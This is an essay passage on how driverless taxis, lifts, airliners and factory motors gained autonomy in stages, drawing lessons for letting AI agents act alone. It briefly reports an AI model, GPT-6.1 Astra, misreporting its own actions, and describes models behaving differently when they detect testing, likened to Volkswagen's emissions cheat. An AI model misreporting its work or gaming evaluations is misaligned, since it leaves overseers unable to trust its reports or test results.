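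Waymo began driving on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 because cars had entered construction zones, recalled about 3,800 cars in June to change their software, and resumed in July. On 5 November, three cars drove into another closed construction zone, and the next day one tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California barred Waymo from all the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere else too.

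By 20 November, Waymo had announced two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company was still working on a remedy for the fault involving closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The crash figures could not have predicted this because they compare driving only on surface streets. Waymo also says the recent construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but a worker behind the barrier is still in danger. The ban was limited to the roads where the fault appeared, so Waymo kept serving passengers on ordinary streets.

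A software fix doesn't always work, even when every car receives it. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update their software because some had passed stopped school buses. Federal regulators opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

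### How Cruise lost its permission

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, expanded more aggressively. In August 2023 a California regulator allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

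California suspended Cruise's permission on 24 October, less than eleven weeks after the company received approval for the full service. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. Within days the company stopped driverless rides in every city, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

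A regulator can learn very little about a crash rate from one crash. Three years later, IIHS still could not calculate a rate for Cruise, because it had data on 50 of the company's crashes but not its mileage. The crash did reveal a dangerous fault, because the software pulled the car over, normally a safe response, with a person underneath. The state also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, after a dispute over whether the company had properly disclosed the dragging. A regulator that relies on a company's reports then has reason to doubt all of them. OpenAI's complaint that GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own actions is serious for the same reason.

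### Lifts without operators

By about 1900, passengers could operate some lifts themselves with push buttons. These lifts were mostly in private houses and small blocks of flats, and large office buildings kept employing operators for another half-century. According to a popular account, passengers were too frightened to ride alone until September 1945, when a strike by New York's lift operators and other building workers brought offices across the city to a standstill and led owners and tenants to prefer automatic lifts.

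The strike happened, but its effect on attitudes is poorly documented. Popular accounts seldom include sales of automatic lifts, or passengers' opinions, from before and after it. The timing and location don't fit the story especially well either. The building usually credited with the first fully automatic office lifts opened in Dallas around 1950, five years after the strike and far from New York.

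Technical progress explains the timing at least as well. An operator in a busy tower lined the car up with each floor, watched the doors and helped decide which lift should answer which call. Engineers automated these duties one at a time, and equipment that could run a whole bank of lifts without attendants reached the market only around the time of the Dallas building. The push-button lift of 1900 could do the job in a small block of flats but not in a skyscraper, so the supposed half-century of distrust was partly a lack of capability.

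The strike may still have mattered, because it showed owners how much they depended on their operators. That would have made automation more attractive even to owners who thought it no safer than before. Operators largely disappeared over the next few decades.

### Why airliners still have pilots

Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an autopilot in 1914. In 1965, a British airliner carrying passengers touched down automatically at Heathrow. More than sixty years later, automation flies much of a typical journey, but large passenger aircraft still have two pilots.

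The gap has narrowed but not closed. Long-distance crews once included a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer, and better equipment replaced them one by one. By the 1980s manufacturers were designing large airliners for two pilots. These pilots deal with what the automation can't, such as a sick passenger, a closed runway or conflicting instrument readings.

Pilots remain partly because they cost little compared with a crash. If two pilots cost €2,000 per flight and a crash costs €1 billion, the pilots are worth paying for if they prevent more than one crash per 500,000 flights. With 150 passengers, they add only about €13 to each ticket.

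One or two passengers usually cover a taxi driver's wages for each ride. Between July and September 2026, Waymo's cars in California drove about eight miles per ride, including empty miles. At Waymo's overall rate of injury crashes, that works out to about 5.5 per million rides. Even if each crash cost €1 million, a safety driver who prevented every one would save only €5.50 per ride, which is probably less than the driver's pay for that ride.

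Keeping a person to supervise a machine also creates risks. According to IIHS, the monotony of supervising partly automated cars tires drivers, and many come to trust the system too much. Pilots get less practice in manual flying when automation does most of it. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and its autopilot switched off. The crew lost control of an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died. A person who reviews an AI model's actions but seldom has to step in may likewise be least prepared for the most serious cases.

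### Electric motors and the cost of rebuilding

Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* describes how factories were slow to adopt electric motors, for reasons that had little to do with distrust. Power stations were selling electricity in American cities by the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power used in factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half.

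In steam-powered factories, one large engine drove every machine through long shafts and belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a big electric motor and left the rest alone, which gained them little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and shut down one part of the factory without stopping the others. But this meant rebuilding, and owners whose factories still made money were in no hurry to do so.

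Many businesses could be using AI lightly for the same reason. Comparing new firms with established ones is one way to tell whether the obstacle is reorganisation or unreliability. If it is reorganisation, a firm that starts with AI and has no old procedures to replace should give it far more freedom than established competitors do. If it is unreliability, new and old firms should both still have a clerk check payments.

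### What the histories have in common

| Machine | Early success | First worked alone in public or at scale | Main cause of delay | Later spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | One public ride in 2015 | Phoenix, October 2020 | Rare, dangerous errors | 500,000 rides a week by March 2026 |
| Office lift | Small buildings by about 1900 | About 1950 | Missing controls for busy towers, and perhaps fear | Operators largely gone within decades |
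| Airliner | Automatic touchdown in 1965 | Not yet | Enormous cost of a crash | Crews down to two |
| Factory motor | 1880s | Did not need separate approval | Need to rebuild factories | Half of mechanical power by about 1920 |

Where safety was the obstacle, people expanded the machine's role in stages. Waymo added passengers, cities and types of road, lifts moved from small buildings to towers, and airlines cut crew jobs one at a time. This fits the model in which machines are allowed to do each task once they fail rarely enough for that task. Expanding in stages also let companies collect evidence from easier work before they tried harder work.

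These examples favour machines that eventually succeeded. People have forgotten many that never became reliable enough, so the table is a poor guide to how long an AI developer should expect to wait, or whether waiting will be enough.

### How AI models differ

A lift company had to fit new controls in each building. Waymo can change the rules for every car at once, as it did when it stopped freeway rides, but it has to buy more cars to grow. Its fleet grew from about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026. An AI developer could let every customer's agent make payments on the same day, with computing power as the main physical limit. It can withdraw that permission just as quickly from a model it hosts.

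AI models also do many different jobs, whereas Waymo's record covers only driving. Even within driving, good results on city streets did not prevent failures at roadworks and around school buses. If a firm wants 670 failure-free trials for each of 200 kinds of office work, and success at one kind is no evidence about the others, it needs 134,000 trials. Success at one job probably is some evidence about similar ones, but there is no agreed way to measure how much. Risky jobs are also harder to exclude. A car's software can keep it off every freeway on a map, but developers have no similar way to mark the point at which an AI model goes from answering a supplier's question to agreeing to a new price.

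Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Older machines have done this only when people designed them to. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, and American regulators exposed the deception in 2015. Training can produce this behaviour in an AI model without anyone intending it.

Waymo's mileage largely avoids this problem because it comes from ordinary service on public roads, where other people also see many of the failures. A video of the car that tried to pass the police in November spread widely online within days. Bystanders can't see what an agent does inside a company's accounts, so the company has to arrange for someone to check its work.
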